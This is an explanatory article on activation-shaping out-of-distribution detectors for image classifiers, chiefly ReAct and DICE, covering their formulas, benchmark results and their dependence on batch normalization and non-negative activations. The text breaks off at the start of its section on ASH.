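# Activation-shaping out-of-distribution detectors and their dependence on batch-normalized convolutional networks

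## What are activation-shaping detectors, and what do they read from a network?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a model learned in training. An image classifier with a thousand classes assigns one of its thousand labels to every picture, even one of an unfamiliar plant, and often with high confidence. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to separate in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the classes and source of the training data, from OOD inputs. What happens to a rejected input depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a human for help, moving to a safe state and refusing to predict.

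Activation-shaping detectors are out-of-distribution detectors that modify a trained classifier. They change the last vector the network computes before its class scores, or the weights that multiply this vector, so that familiar and unfamiliar images score further apart. The best-known are ReAct (2021), DICE (2022), ASH (2022) and SCALE (2024). Researchers developed them on convolutional networks, chiefly ResNet-50, and several fail on vision transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a set of patches. The proposed explanations all concern the network's last few operations: how it normalizes its activations, whether those activations can be negative, and what distribution they follow.

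### The task and the usual recipe

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) considers a classifier trained on samples from one distribution, with K possible labels. At test time, inputs may also come from a second distribution whose labels do not overlap with those K. The detector must decide which distribution a single input came from. A change of style or image quality does not make an input out-of-distribution (OOD), since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, classes such images as in-distribution (ID).

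Activation shaping is post-hoc, which means that it leaves training alone. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the paper that introduced ASH, spell out the recipe that post-hoc work normally follows:

1. Train a classifier on ID data and freeze its parameters.
2. Feed it OOD inputs at test time.
3. Turn its output into a score.
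4. Measure how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs.

Post-hoc methods are appealing partly because anyone can apply them to a downloaded model. Zhang and colleagues also found that they performed best on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, though methods that alter training did better on the much smaller CIFAR datasets.

### From activations to a score

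The classifiers in question split into two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns an image $x$ into a vector of $m$ numbers, the penultimate activations $z = h(x)$. ResNet-50 has $m = 2048$; MobileNetV2, a lighter network for mobile devices, has $m = 1280$. A linear head then multiplies the vector by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$:

$$f(x) = Wz + b, \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{ki}\, z_i + b_k .$$

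The outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the logits, one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. A logit-based score depends on the image only through $z$.

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the model gives its top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

The energy score skips the division and takes the logarithm of the sum:

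$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} .$$

In both cases a higher value suggests an ID input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as the negative of the formula above, and classifies an input as OOD when its negative energy, which is the formula's value, falls below the threshold.

With three classes and logits of (2, 0, 0), the MSP is 0.79 and the energy score is 2.24. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the MSP at 0.79 but raises the energy score to 12.24, because the MSP depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their general level. The energy score lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, where $\log K$ is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. In *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) found that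 the largest logit accounts for an average of 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images on an unmodified ResNet-50. Changing the largest logit therefore changes the energy score by almost the same amount, including when an operation changes it more for one group than for the other. Sun and colleagues and Djurisic and colleagues both use energy as their default score.

The four methods act on different parts of the product $Wz$. ReAct lowers every activation above a fixed cap to that cap. ASH sets most of an input's activations to zero and, in its stronger versions, increases the rest or makes them all equal. SCALE multiplies all of an input's activations by one factor computed from that input. DICE removes some of the weights in $W$ and leaves $z$ unchanged, so strictly speaking it does not shape activations, but it belongs with the others because it also changes which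 activations contribute to a logit.

### AUROC and FPR95

Papers in this field report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a test contains 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Two of the ID images score 3 and 7, and the other 18 score above 10. The OOD images score 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. AUROC is the share of the 20 × 5 = 100 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. This is true of all 90 pairs involving the 18 high-scoring ID images, three pairs involving the image at 7 and one involving the image at 3, so the AUROC is 94%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%, the threshold must be lowered to 7. Two of the five OOD images, those scoring 8 and 9, are then accepted too, so the FPR95 is 40%.

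The same 25 scores give an AUROC of 94%, which suggests a good detector, and an FPR95 of 40%, which suggests a mediocre one. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, whereas FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images lie. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%. An AUROC below 50% means that OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

Papers also differ in which group they call positive. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, treat ID inputs as the positives, as in the example, and so do the ReAct and ASH papers. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, a detector would have to catch all five OOD images and would reject two of the 20 ID images in doing so, which gives an FPR95 of 10% instead of 40%.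 AUROC is the same either way. Kim and colleagues use the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets but define FPR95 with ID as positive, as the ReAct and ASH papers do.

### Stored statistics and per-input statistics

Deep networks repeatedly standardize their intermediate values, and the main schemes differ in where the mean and the variance come from. Batch normalization works on one channel $c$ at a time, a channel being the map of values that one learned filter produces:

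$$\text{BN}(z_c) = \gamma_c\, \frac{z_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_c .$$

The scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are learned parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network estimates $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ over the training images, stores them, and applies the stored values to every test input. At test time, batch normalization is a fixed stretch and shift of each channel, so unusually large values in an OOD image remain unusually large after normalization. For example, if a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 1, with $\gamma_c = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$, a value of 6 becomes 4 whatever else the image contains.

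Layer normalization stores no mean or variance. It takes both from the feature vector of the input in hand:

$$\text{LN}(z)_i = \gamma_i\, \frac{z_i - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(z) + \epsilon}} + \beta_i, \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} z_j, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\bigl(z_j - \mu(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

Only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from training. Before the learned scale and shift, layer normalization turns the vector (6, 2, 2, 2), which has mean 3 and variance 3, into roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The vector (60, 20, 20, 20) gives the same result, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the overall size. Subtracting the mean makes the standardized values sum to zero, so some must be negative unless all are equal, even when every input is positive.

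Group normalization divides the channels into groups and computes one mean and one variance for each group, over all the channels $c$ in the group and all the positions $p$ of a single image:

$$\text{GN}(z)_{c,p} = \gamma_c\, \frac{z_{c,p} - \mu_{g(c)}(z)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{g(c)}(z) + \epsilon}} + \beta_c ,$$

where $g(c)$ is the group that contains channel $c$. It too stores only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Designers typically use it as a replacement for batch normalization inside convolutional networks, where a ReLU usually follows. A ResNet with group normalization therefore combines per-input statistics with non-negative activations, and that combination makes it possible to test the two suspected causes separately.

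### How six networks end

Whether $z$ can contain negative numbers depends on the last nonlinearity and on what comes after it. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and ReLU6 also caps values at 6. SiLU multiplies a value by its sigmoid, so its outputs can be negative but not below about −0.28. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, has a similar shape and a minimum near −0.17.

ResNet-50 ends with a convolution, batch normalization, the addition of the block's input (a skip connection) and a ReLU. Average pooling then replaces each channel's map with its mean. Since ReLU outputs are non-negative, every entry of $z$ is too. MobileNetV2 ends with a convolution, batch normalization, ReLU6 and pooling, so its activations lie between 0 and 6. EfficientNet follows the same order but uses SiLU, whose minimum is about −0.28, so its pooled activations can't fall below that value.

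In the three layer-normalized networks, the last nonlinearity is inside a block, and other operations follow it. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers, has a GELU in its final block, followed by a linear layer, a skip addition, pooling, and layer normalization. The vision transformer (ViT) also applies layer normalization at the end, and its linear head takes a single vector, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, normalizes the vector at each position before pooling, so the variance of the final vector can differ between images. That vector's mean before the learned scale and shift is still zero, so negative entries remain.

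| Network | Last steps before the linear head | Normalization | Last nonlinearity | Can penultimate activations be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution, batch norm, skip addition, ReLU, average pooling | batch | ReLU | No |
| MobileNetV2 | convolution, batch norm, ReLU6, average pooling | batch | ReLU6 | No |
| EfficientNet-B1 | convolution, batch norm, SiLU, average pooling | batch | SiLU | Yes, down to about −0.28 |
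| ConvNeXt-B | GELU, linear layer, skip addition, average pooling, layer norm | layer | GELU | Yes |
| ViT-B/16 | GELU, linear layer, skip addition, layer norm, class token | layer | GELU | Yes |
| Swin-B | GELU, linear layer, skip addition, layer norm, average pooling | layer | GELU | Yes |

Measurements by Kim and colleagues match the table. They plotted the penultimate activations of ImageNet test images and found only non-negative values on ResNet-50, but a substantial share of negative values on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. They count EfficientNet-B1 among the networks with negative activations, although most of its values are non-negative.

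Comparing "CNNs" with "transformers" mixes the effects of architecture, normalization and activation sign. Results for two rows of the table, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, help separate these effects. ConvNeXt is convolutional, but its final layers resemble a transformer's. EfficientNet uses batch normalization, but its activations can be negative.

### Two ImageNet test suites

Most of the ImageNet results for these methods come from one of two collections of OOD images. Huang and Li assembled the older one, and the ReAct and ASH papers adopted it. It has four parts:

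- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 hand-picked species.
- SUN: 10,000 scene images from 50 nature-related categories.
- Places: another 10,000 scene images, from 50 categories.
- Textures: the full set of 5,640 images of patterns.

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps iNaturalist and Textures, drops the two scene collections and adds three other sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger database that also contains the ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO has 5,879 images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected individually to make sure that none shows an ImageNet-1K object. OpenImage-O is a broad selection from the Open Images collection. SSB-hard and NINCO form the near-OOD group, and the other three sets form the far-OOD group. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, because they found it hard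 to separate near from far by meaning with 1,000 diverse classes.

The suites also differ in how researchers tune a method. OpenOOD v1.5 reserves 5,000 ImageNet images and part of OpenImage-O for tuning, and tests on the other 45,000 ImageNet images. Sun and colleagues used images of pure Gaussian noise to choose ReAct's cap.

Averages from the two suites are not comparable. The plain energy score on ResNet-50 shows why, since no shaping method is involved. Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.17% and an FPR95 of 58.41% on the four-dataset suite. Kim and colleagues report 83.71% and 64.91% on the five sets of OpenOOD v1.5. On the two sets that both suites contain, the papers nearly agree:

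| Energy score, ResNet-50 | AUROC in Sun and colleagues | AUROC in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 90.61% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 86.74% |
| SUN | 85.89% | not in suite |
| Places | 82.86% | not in suite |
| OpenImage-O | not in suite | 89.15% |
| NINCO | not in suite | 79.70% |
| SSB-hard | not in suite | 72.35% |

The drop in the average comes from NINCO and SSB-hard. The gap is wider for ReAct, whose average FPR95 is 31.43% in the first paper and 50.72% in the second. Papers also summarize OpenOOD v1.5 results differently. Zhang and colleagues give separate near-OOD and far-OOD figures, while Kim and colleagues average over all five sets.

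Mislabelled test images distort results on both suites, to different degrees. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each common test set and counted those that show an object from an ImageNet-1K class. The share was 59.5% for Places, 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist. They give no figure for SUN, but its categories include cornfield, hayfield and ocean, which they object to in Places. Even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 well above zero on such data.

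The errors also penalize better classifiers. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a ViT recognizes the oranges behind a flying fox and is therefore confident, which counts as wrongly accepting an OOD image. A ResNet-50 misses the oranges and classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counts as a correct rejection. A raw comparison of a ViT with a ResNet-50 is therefore biased against the ViT. Comparing scores with and without shaping on the same network is safer, but the errors can still affect the result. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images, the gap between the two detectors they ran on a ViT grew.

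## How do ReAct and DICE work?

ReAct and DICE are the two oldest of the four methods, and both are based on plots of how a trained network responds to familiar and unfamiliar images. In ReAct's plots, a few activations were far larger than normal, so the method caps them. DICE deletes the weights with the lowest average contributions to a class score, because its plots showed many units making erratic contributions to that score.

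### ReAct caps large activations

Sun and colleagues passed ImageNet images and iNaturalist plant photographs through a ResNet-50 and plotted the mean and standard deviation of each unit of the penultimate vector. For ImageNet images, both values were nearly constant across units. For the plants, the means varied widely, with sharp positive peaks at some units. The distribution of these means was positively skewed, with a heavier right tail. The SUN, Places and Textures datasets produced the same skew. Sun and colleagues suspected that batch normalization causes the pattern, though they also found it in networks with other kinds of normalization.

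A few very large activations can raise a logit enough to make an unfamiliar image look familiar. ReAct, short for "rectified activations", replaces every activation above a cap $c$ with $c$ and then computes the logits as usual:

$$\bar z_i = \min(z_i, c), \qquad f^{\text{ReAct}}(x) = W\bar z + b .$$

ReAct applies the same cap to all units. Sun and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data, which gave $c = 1.00$ on ResNet-50.

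Suppose a class gives weight 1 to each of four units. An ID image with activations (0.9, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1) has a logit of 4.0, and an OOD image with activations (0.2, 4.0, 0.3, 0.1) has a logit of 4.6, so the OOD image looks more like ID data. Capping each activation at 1 lowers the ID logit only to 3.7, but lowers the OOD logit to 1.6.

On the four-dataset ImageNet suite, ReAct cut the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.41% to 31.43% on ResNet-50 and from 62.39% to 45.02% on MobileNetV2. Average AUROC rose from 86.17% to 92.95% on ResNet-50 and from 84.91% to 89.47% on MobileNetV2.

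| FPR95 | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, ReAct | MobileNetV2, energy | MobileNetV2, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 59.50% | 42.40% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 62.65% | 47.69% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 69.37% | 51.56% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 58.05% | 38.42% |
| Average | 58.41% | 31.43% | 62.39% | 45.02% |

On ResNet-50, ReAct helped least on Textures, where FPR95 fell by about 6 points, compared with 35 on iNaturalist. On MobileNetV2, FPR95 fell most on Textures, by almost 20 points. The gain therefore depends on the network as well as the test images, even when both networks use batch normalization and a ReLU-type final nonlinearity.

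### How low the cap can go

Sun and colleagues also varied the percentile that sets the cap. They report these averages for ResNet-50:

| Percentile | Cap $c$ | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
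| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

A cap that lowers only the top 1% of ID activations gives about half of the best improvement in FPR95 without reducing accuracy. A cap at the 65th percentile makes detection worse than no cap at all. A cap at the 10th percentile sets most activations to 0.06, which makes the vectors of different images nearly identical, and the classifier gets only about one ImageNet image in 80 right.

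The percentile therefore needs tuning, but real OOD images are not available for this. Sun and colleagues instead used Gaussian noise images, which are a plausible substitute because they also trigger excessively high activations. The tuning does not need to be exact, since FPR95 stays within about 4 points of its best value from the 85th to the 95th percentile.

At the 90th percentile, ID accuracy falls by 1.3 points. Djurisic and colleagues put the loss at 2.4 points because they start from a higher accuracy for the unmodified network, 76.13%. They count this against ReAct because they want one modified network to both classify images and detect OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues point out that the loss can be avoided by using the original activations to classify the images the detector accepts, which requires a second pass through the final linear layer.

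The position of the cap matters too. When Sun and colleagues applied ReAct after the first, second or third of ResNet-50's four groups of residual blocks, FPR95 was 84.83%, 76.25% and 63.87% respectively, each worse than the 58.41% without ReAct. They explain that early layers respond to low-level features, which ID and OOD images share, so their activations differ little there.

ReAct also helps other scores, but less. With maximum softmax probability (MSP), it lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet by about 9 points, from 66.95% to 58.28%, compared with 27 points for the energy score. We would expect this smaller gain if ReAct mainly lowers the general level of an OOD image's logits, because MSP does not depend on that level.

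Results on the small-image CIFAR datasets were more mixed. With a ResNet-18, ReAct reduced FPR95 from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100. But on LSUN-Crop, one of the six OOD sets, it raised FPR95 from 10.19% to 16.99% for CIFAR-10 and from 34.78% to 39.99% for CIFAR-100.

### A model of what the cap removes

To explain these gains, Sun and colleagues model the activations as random variables. They assume that every activation of an ID image follows the same rectified Gaussian distribution: draw a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and pass it through a ReLU. A cap at $c$ then lowers the average activation by

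$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[z-\bar z] = \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. This is the average amount by which an activation exceeds the cap, counting zero for those that do not.

For OOD images, each unit has its own center, and the centers follow a positively skewed distribution. Individual activations then vary normally around their unit's center. Sun and colleagues approximate the combined distribution, before rectification, with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution. This is a bell curve whose left half has width $(1+\epsilon)\sigma$ and whose right half has width $(1-\epsilon)\sigma$, so a negative $\epsilon$ gives it a longer right tail. The average reduction becomes

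$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[z-\bar z] = (1-\epsilon)^2\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{(1-\epsilon)\sigma}\right) - (1-\epsilon)(c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{(1-\epsilon)\sigma}\right)\right].$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, this formula equals the ID formula. The reduction grows with the spread $\sigma$ and with positive skew, the two features that distinguish OOD from ID activations in the plots.

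Sun and colleagues illustrate the formula with $\mu = 0.5$ and $c = 1$:

- With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no skew, the cap is one standard deviation above the center, and the reduction is $0.5 \times 0.242 - 0.5 \times 0.159 \approx 0.04$.
- With $\sigma = 1$ and no skew, it is $0.352 - 0.5 \times 0.309 \approx 0.20$.
- With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = -0.4$, the right half has width 1.4, and the reduction is $1.96 \times 0.374 - 1.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.360 \approx 0.48$.

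If the first case represents ID images and the third OOD images, the cap takes about twelve times as much from the OOD activations. The averages before and after the cap are also informative:

| Case | Mean activation before | Reduction | Mean activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon = -0.4$ | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

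In the third case $\mu$ marks the peak of the curve, and the long right tail pulls the mean well above it. The OOD activations are therefore larger on average than the ID activations, and the cap shrinks the difference from 0.64 to 0.20 without reversing it. These settings are illustrative and do not describe a particular network, but they show that the theory explains only a change in the gap between the groups, not why ID images have higher scores in the first place. Those higher scores depend on how well an image's pattern of activations matches the weights of a class, and a model in which all units behave alike has no such patterns.

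### From activations to logits

The detector reads logits, so the argument needs a further step. Let $\delta > 0$ be the extra amount that an average OOD activation loses, and assume that it is the same for every unit. The extra reduction in the logit of class $k$ is then

$$\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{ki} .$$

This is positive only if the weights of class $k$ add up to a positive number. Sun and colleagues assume that this holds for every class. They argue that the assumption loses no generality, because adding a positive constant $a$ to every weight does not change the predicted probabilities.

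Adding the constant $a$ to every final-layer weight leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it adds $a\sum_i \bar z_i$, which varies from image to image, to every logit and therefore to the energy score. Since ReAct uses the energy score by default, adding the constant produces a different detector, one that also gives higher scores to images with a large total activation.

Ordinary training does not make the condition true either. The cross-entropy gradients of a unit's weights sum to zero across the classes, and weight decay shrinks whatever sum the weights started with. The entries of $W$ therefore add up to roughly zero, and some classes will usually have a negative sum. Sun and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and they ran their main experiments without it. They also found that adding the constant improved detection.

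A second gap is that the derivation compares the average reduction of one fixed logit, whereas the energy score mostly follows the largest logit, whose class varies from image to image. The theory makes ReAct's success plausible, but the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Is a cap the best choice?

Later work asked what the best function of a single activation would be. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, looked for a function $g$ that widens the gap between the average ID and OOD activation while changing ID activations as little as possible. They minimized

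$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Setting the derivative to zero separately at each value of $z$ gives

$$g^*(z) - z = \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of ID and OOD activations. The best function lowers values that are more common among OOD images and raises values that are more common among ID images.

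When Xu and colleagues estimated the densities from ImageNet and several OOD sets, the function lowered very small and very large activations and raised those in between. ReAct only lowers the very large ones. Their method, VRA, keeps ReAct's cap and also sets activations below a lower threshold to zero. On ResNet-50, this reduced average FPR95 from ReAct's 31.43% to 25.49%, and a variant that also adds a constant to the middle range reached 23.31%. Very large activations are therefore only part of what distinguishes OOD inputs on this network.

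In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare whole distributions instead of averages. Their objective rewards a shaped activation for separating ID from OOD inputs and penalizes it for retaining other information. When the penalty is strong, the best shaping function clips large values much as ReAct does, and they associate this setting with noisier OOD data. When the penalty is weak, the function slopes downward at large values, so it maps the largest activations below more moderate ones. Whether a flat cap is best therefore depends on assumptions about OOD data that a user can't check in advance.

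### DICE removes weights

ReAct uses only activations. Sun's dissertation, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), presents DICE as the follow-up that uses weights and activations together. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) starts from the product $W_{ki}z_i$, the contribution of unit $i$ to the logit of class $k$.

The DICE paper sorted the units of a CIFAR-10 network by their average contribution to the logit for "airplane". For airplane images, only a subset of the units contributed to the logit. For OOD images, which were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the contributions of a sizable share of the units varied strongly from image to image. The logit is the sum of these contributions, so it also varies more, and some OOD images receive high scores.

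DICE, short for "directed sparsification", first measures the average contribution of each weight over the ID training data:

$$V_{ki} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[W_{ki}\,z_i] = W_{ki}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[z_i] .$$

The second equality holds because the weight is fixed. A weight's contribution is thus its value times the mean activation of its unit, and the mean covers images of all classes, not only those of class $k$. DICE then keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero:

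$$f^{\text{DICE}}(x) = (M \odot W)\,z + b ,$$

where $M$ contains a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each weight that goes, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The sparsity $p$ is the share of weights that DICE removes. Sun and Li tuned it on Gaussian noise images and chose 0.7 for ImageNet and 0.9 for CIFAR. ResNet-50's final layer has about 2.05 million weights, so DICE keeps some 614,000 of them.

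DICE differs from ordinary pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. For example, if three units have mean activations 2, 1 and 0.5, and a class gives them weights 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8, their contributions are the products 0.6, −0.6 and 0.4. If two weights may stay, DICE keeps the first and third because their contributions are highest, while ordinary pruning keeps the second and third because those weights are largest in absolute value.

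DICE ranks the weights of all classes in a single list, so it can delete every weight of a class, leaving a logit that equals the bias for every image. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) points out this flaw and introduces DICE-COL, which removes the same share of weights from each class. On CIFAR-10, DICE-COL raised AUROC from 78.34% to 84.15% on near-OOD sets and from 84.23% to 88.38% on far-OOD sets. On ImageNet the two versions differed by at most 0.6 points, so the flaw has little effect on the ImageNet results.

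### What DICE achieved, alone and with ReAct

On ResNet-50, DICE reduced the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75% and raised AUROC from 86.17% to 90.77%, slightly less than ReAct managed. Sun and Li also applied both methods at once, capping the activations and pruning the weights:

| FPR95, ResNet-50 | ReAct | DICE | DICE and ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38% | 25.63% | 18.64% |
| SUN | 24.20% | 35.15% | 25.45% |
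| Places | 33.85% | 46.49% | 36.86% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 31.72% | 28.07% |
| Average | 31.43% | 34.75% | 27.25% |

Combining ReAct with DICE improved on ReAct alone by 4 points on average, almost entirely because of Textures, where ReAct was weak and DICE was strong. On the two scene collections, adding DICE made ReAct slightly worse. The gain was larger on MobileNetV2. Djurisic and colleagues ran DICE on that network and report an average FPR95 of 45.02% for ReAct, 41.92% for DICE and 31.64% for the two combined.

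For their CIFAR experiments, Sun and Li used a DenseNet-101, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. DICE reduced average FPR95 from 26.55% to 20.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 49.72% on CIFAR-100. ReAct reduced the CIFAR-10 average only to 26.45%. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li report that DICE beat ReAct by 12.55 points, based on an average of 62.27% for ReAct. But their ReAct results on the six individual test sets average 65.86%, which Xu and colleagues also report, so the lead is closer to 16 points.

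DICE did not help on every set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, FPR95 on the Places365 scenes rose from 39.40% to 48.59%.

### The variance lemma

Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on variance. For one class and OOD inputs, they treat the contributions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ as independent random variables with variances $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_m^2$, numbered from the lowest average ID contribution to the highest. The full logit is their sum plus a constant. DICE drops the first $t$ terms. Variances of independent variables add up, so

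$$\operatorname{Var}[f_k] - \operatorname{Var}[f_k^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma_i^2 .$$

Real activations are correlated, and the general formula contains covariances:

$$\sum_{i\le t}\Bigl(\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{j>i}\operatorname{Cov}(v_i,v_j)\Bigr) .$$

This reduction can in principle be negative, when the dropped terms tend to offset the others. Sun and Li tested the CIFAR-10 network on SVHN images, where they found that most covariances were close to zero and measured a reduction of 4.6.

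The lemma is true but explains little by itself. If the terms are independent, dropping any set of them lowers the variance, even if the set includes the terms that matter most for recognizing the class. Lower variance alone also does not separate ID from OOD images. Halving every logit cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the ranking of images by their largest logit unchanged. Separation depends on the distance between the average ID and OOD scores relative to their spread, and the lemma does not cover averages.

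Sun and Li measured the averages instead. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the mean largest logit of ID images exceeded that of OOD images by 6.67 without pruning, and by between 7.28 and 8.04 at sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. They also note that pruning reduces the variance for ID images. The case for DICE therefore rests on a proven effect on the spread of each logit and an observed increase in the gap between the ID and OOD averages.

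Their comparison of pruning methods shows why the choice of weights is decisive. Each method removed 70% of ResNet-50's final weights or units:

| What the method removes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| Random weights | 76.28% | 76.55% |
| Random units | 83.91% | 64.98% |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.81% | 87.08% |
| Units with the smallest weights overall | 90.80% | 49.15% |
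| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75% | 90.77% |

Random removal made detection much worse than no pruning, although the lemma implies that it also lowers variance. Removing the weights closest to zero helped a little. Sun and Li argue that this method does worse than DICE because it keeps large negative weights. Their explanation is supported by a CIFAR-100 test, where keeping the most negative contributions along with the most positive ones gave an FPR95 of 59.93%, compared with 49.72% for the most positive alone.

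The effect of sparsity on ImageNet also indicates that most of DICE's benefit there comes from removing the most negative contributions. Removing only the lowest 10% of contributions reduced FPR95 from 58.41% to 40.25%, about three-quarters of the full gain. Between 30% and 70% sparsity, FPR95 stayed near 34.6%, because the weights in the middle contribute little for either group. It rose to 40.10% at 90% sparsity and 75.79% at 99%. Pruning at the chosen 70% lowered ID accuracy from 75.20% to 73.82%, but as with ReAct, the original weights can still be used to predict the class.

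### What depends on rectified activations

Both methods were designed for penultimate activations that cannot be negative, but they depend on this in different ways.

ReAct's formula for the average reduction holds whether or not negative activations are set to zero first, because the cap is positive and only values above it count. The design of the method, however, depends on that floor at zero. With the floor, an activation can be extreme in only one direction, so a single upper cap deals with every extreme value. Without it, a unit could reach −4 for an OOD image, which would add 2 points to the logit of a class with a weight of −0.5 on that unit, and $\min(z, c)$ would not remove them. The positive skew is a further assumption. Sun and colleagues observed it in the networks they examined but did not establish its cause, so their theory does not imply it for a network that ends differently.

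DICE relies on rectification when it ranks weights by their average contribution to a class's logit. Because a rectified unit's activation is never negative, its contribution is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. A weight that lowers the logit on average therefore does not raise it for any image, and a unit whose average activation is zero is never active. This makes the average a reasonable summary of each weight's effect.

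DICE's average contributions can be misleading when activations take both signs. For example, a unit that equals 2 for half of the ID images and −2 for the other half has a mean of zero, so DICE gives all of its weights a contribution of zero and ranks them below any weight with even a small positive contribution. Yet the unit changes the logits of every image, and its sign may distinguish two groups of classes. The variance lemma still holds because it requires no assumption about signs, but the ranking no longer identifies the weights that matter for ID images.

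## How do ASH and SCALE work?

ASH and SCALE compute everything from the input image, whereas ReAct uses an activation cap and DICE uses a table of average contributions, both estimated on ID data. Another group developed SCALE after concluding that ASH's zeroing of small activations hurt detection more than it helped.

### Three versions of ASH

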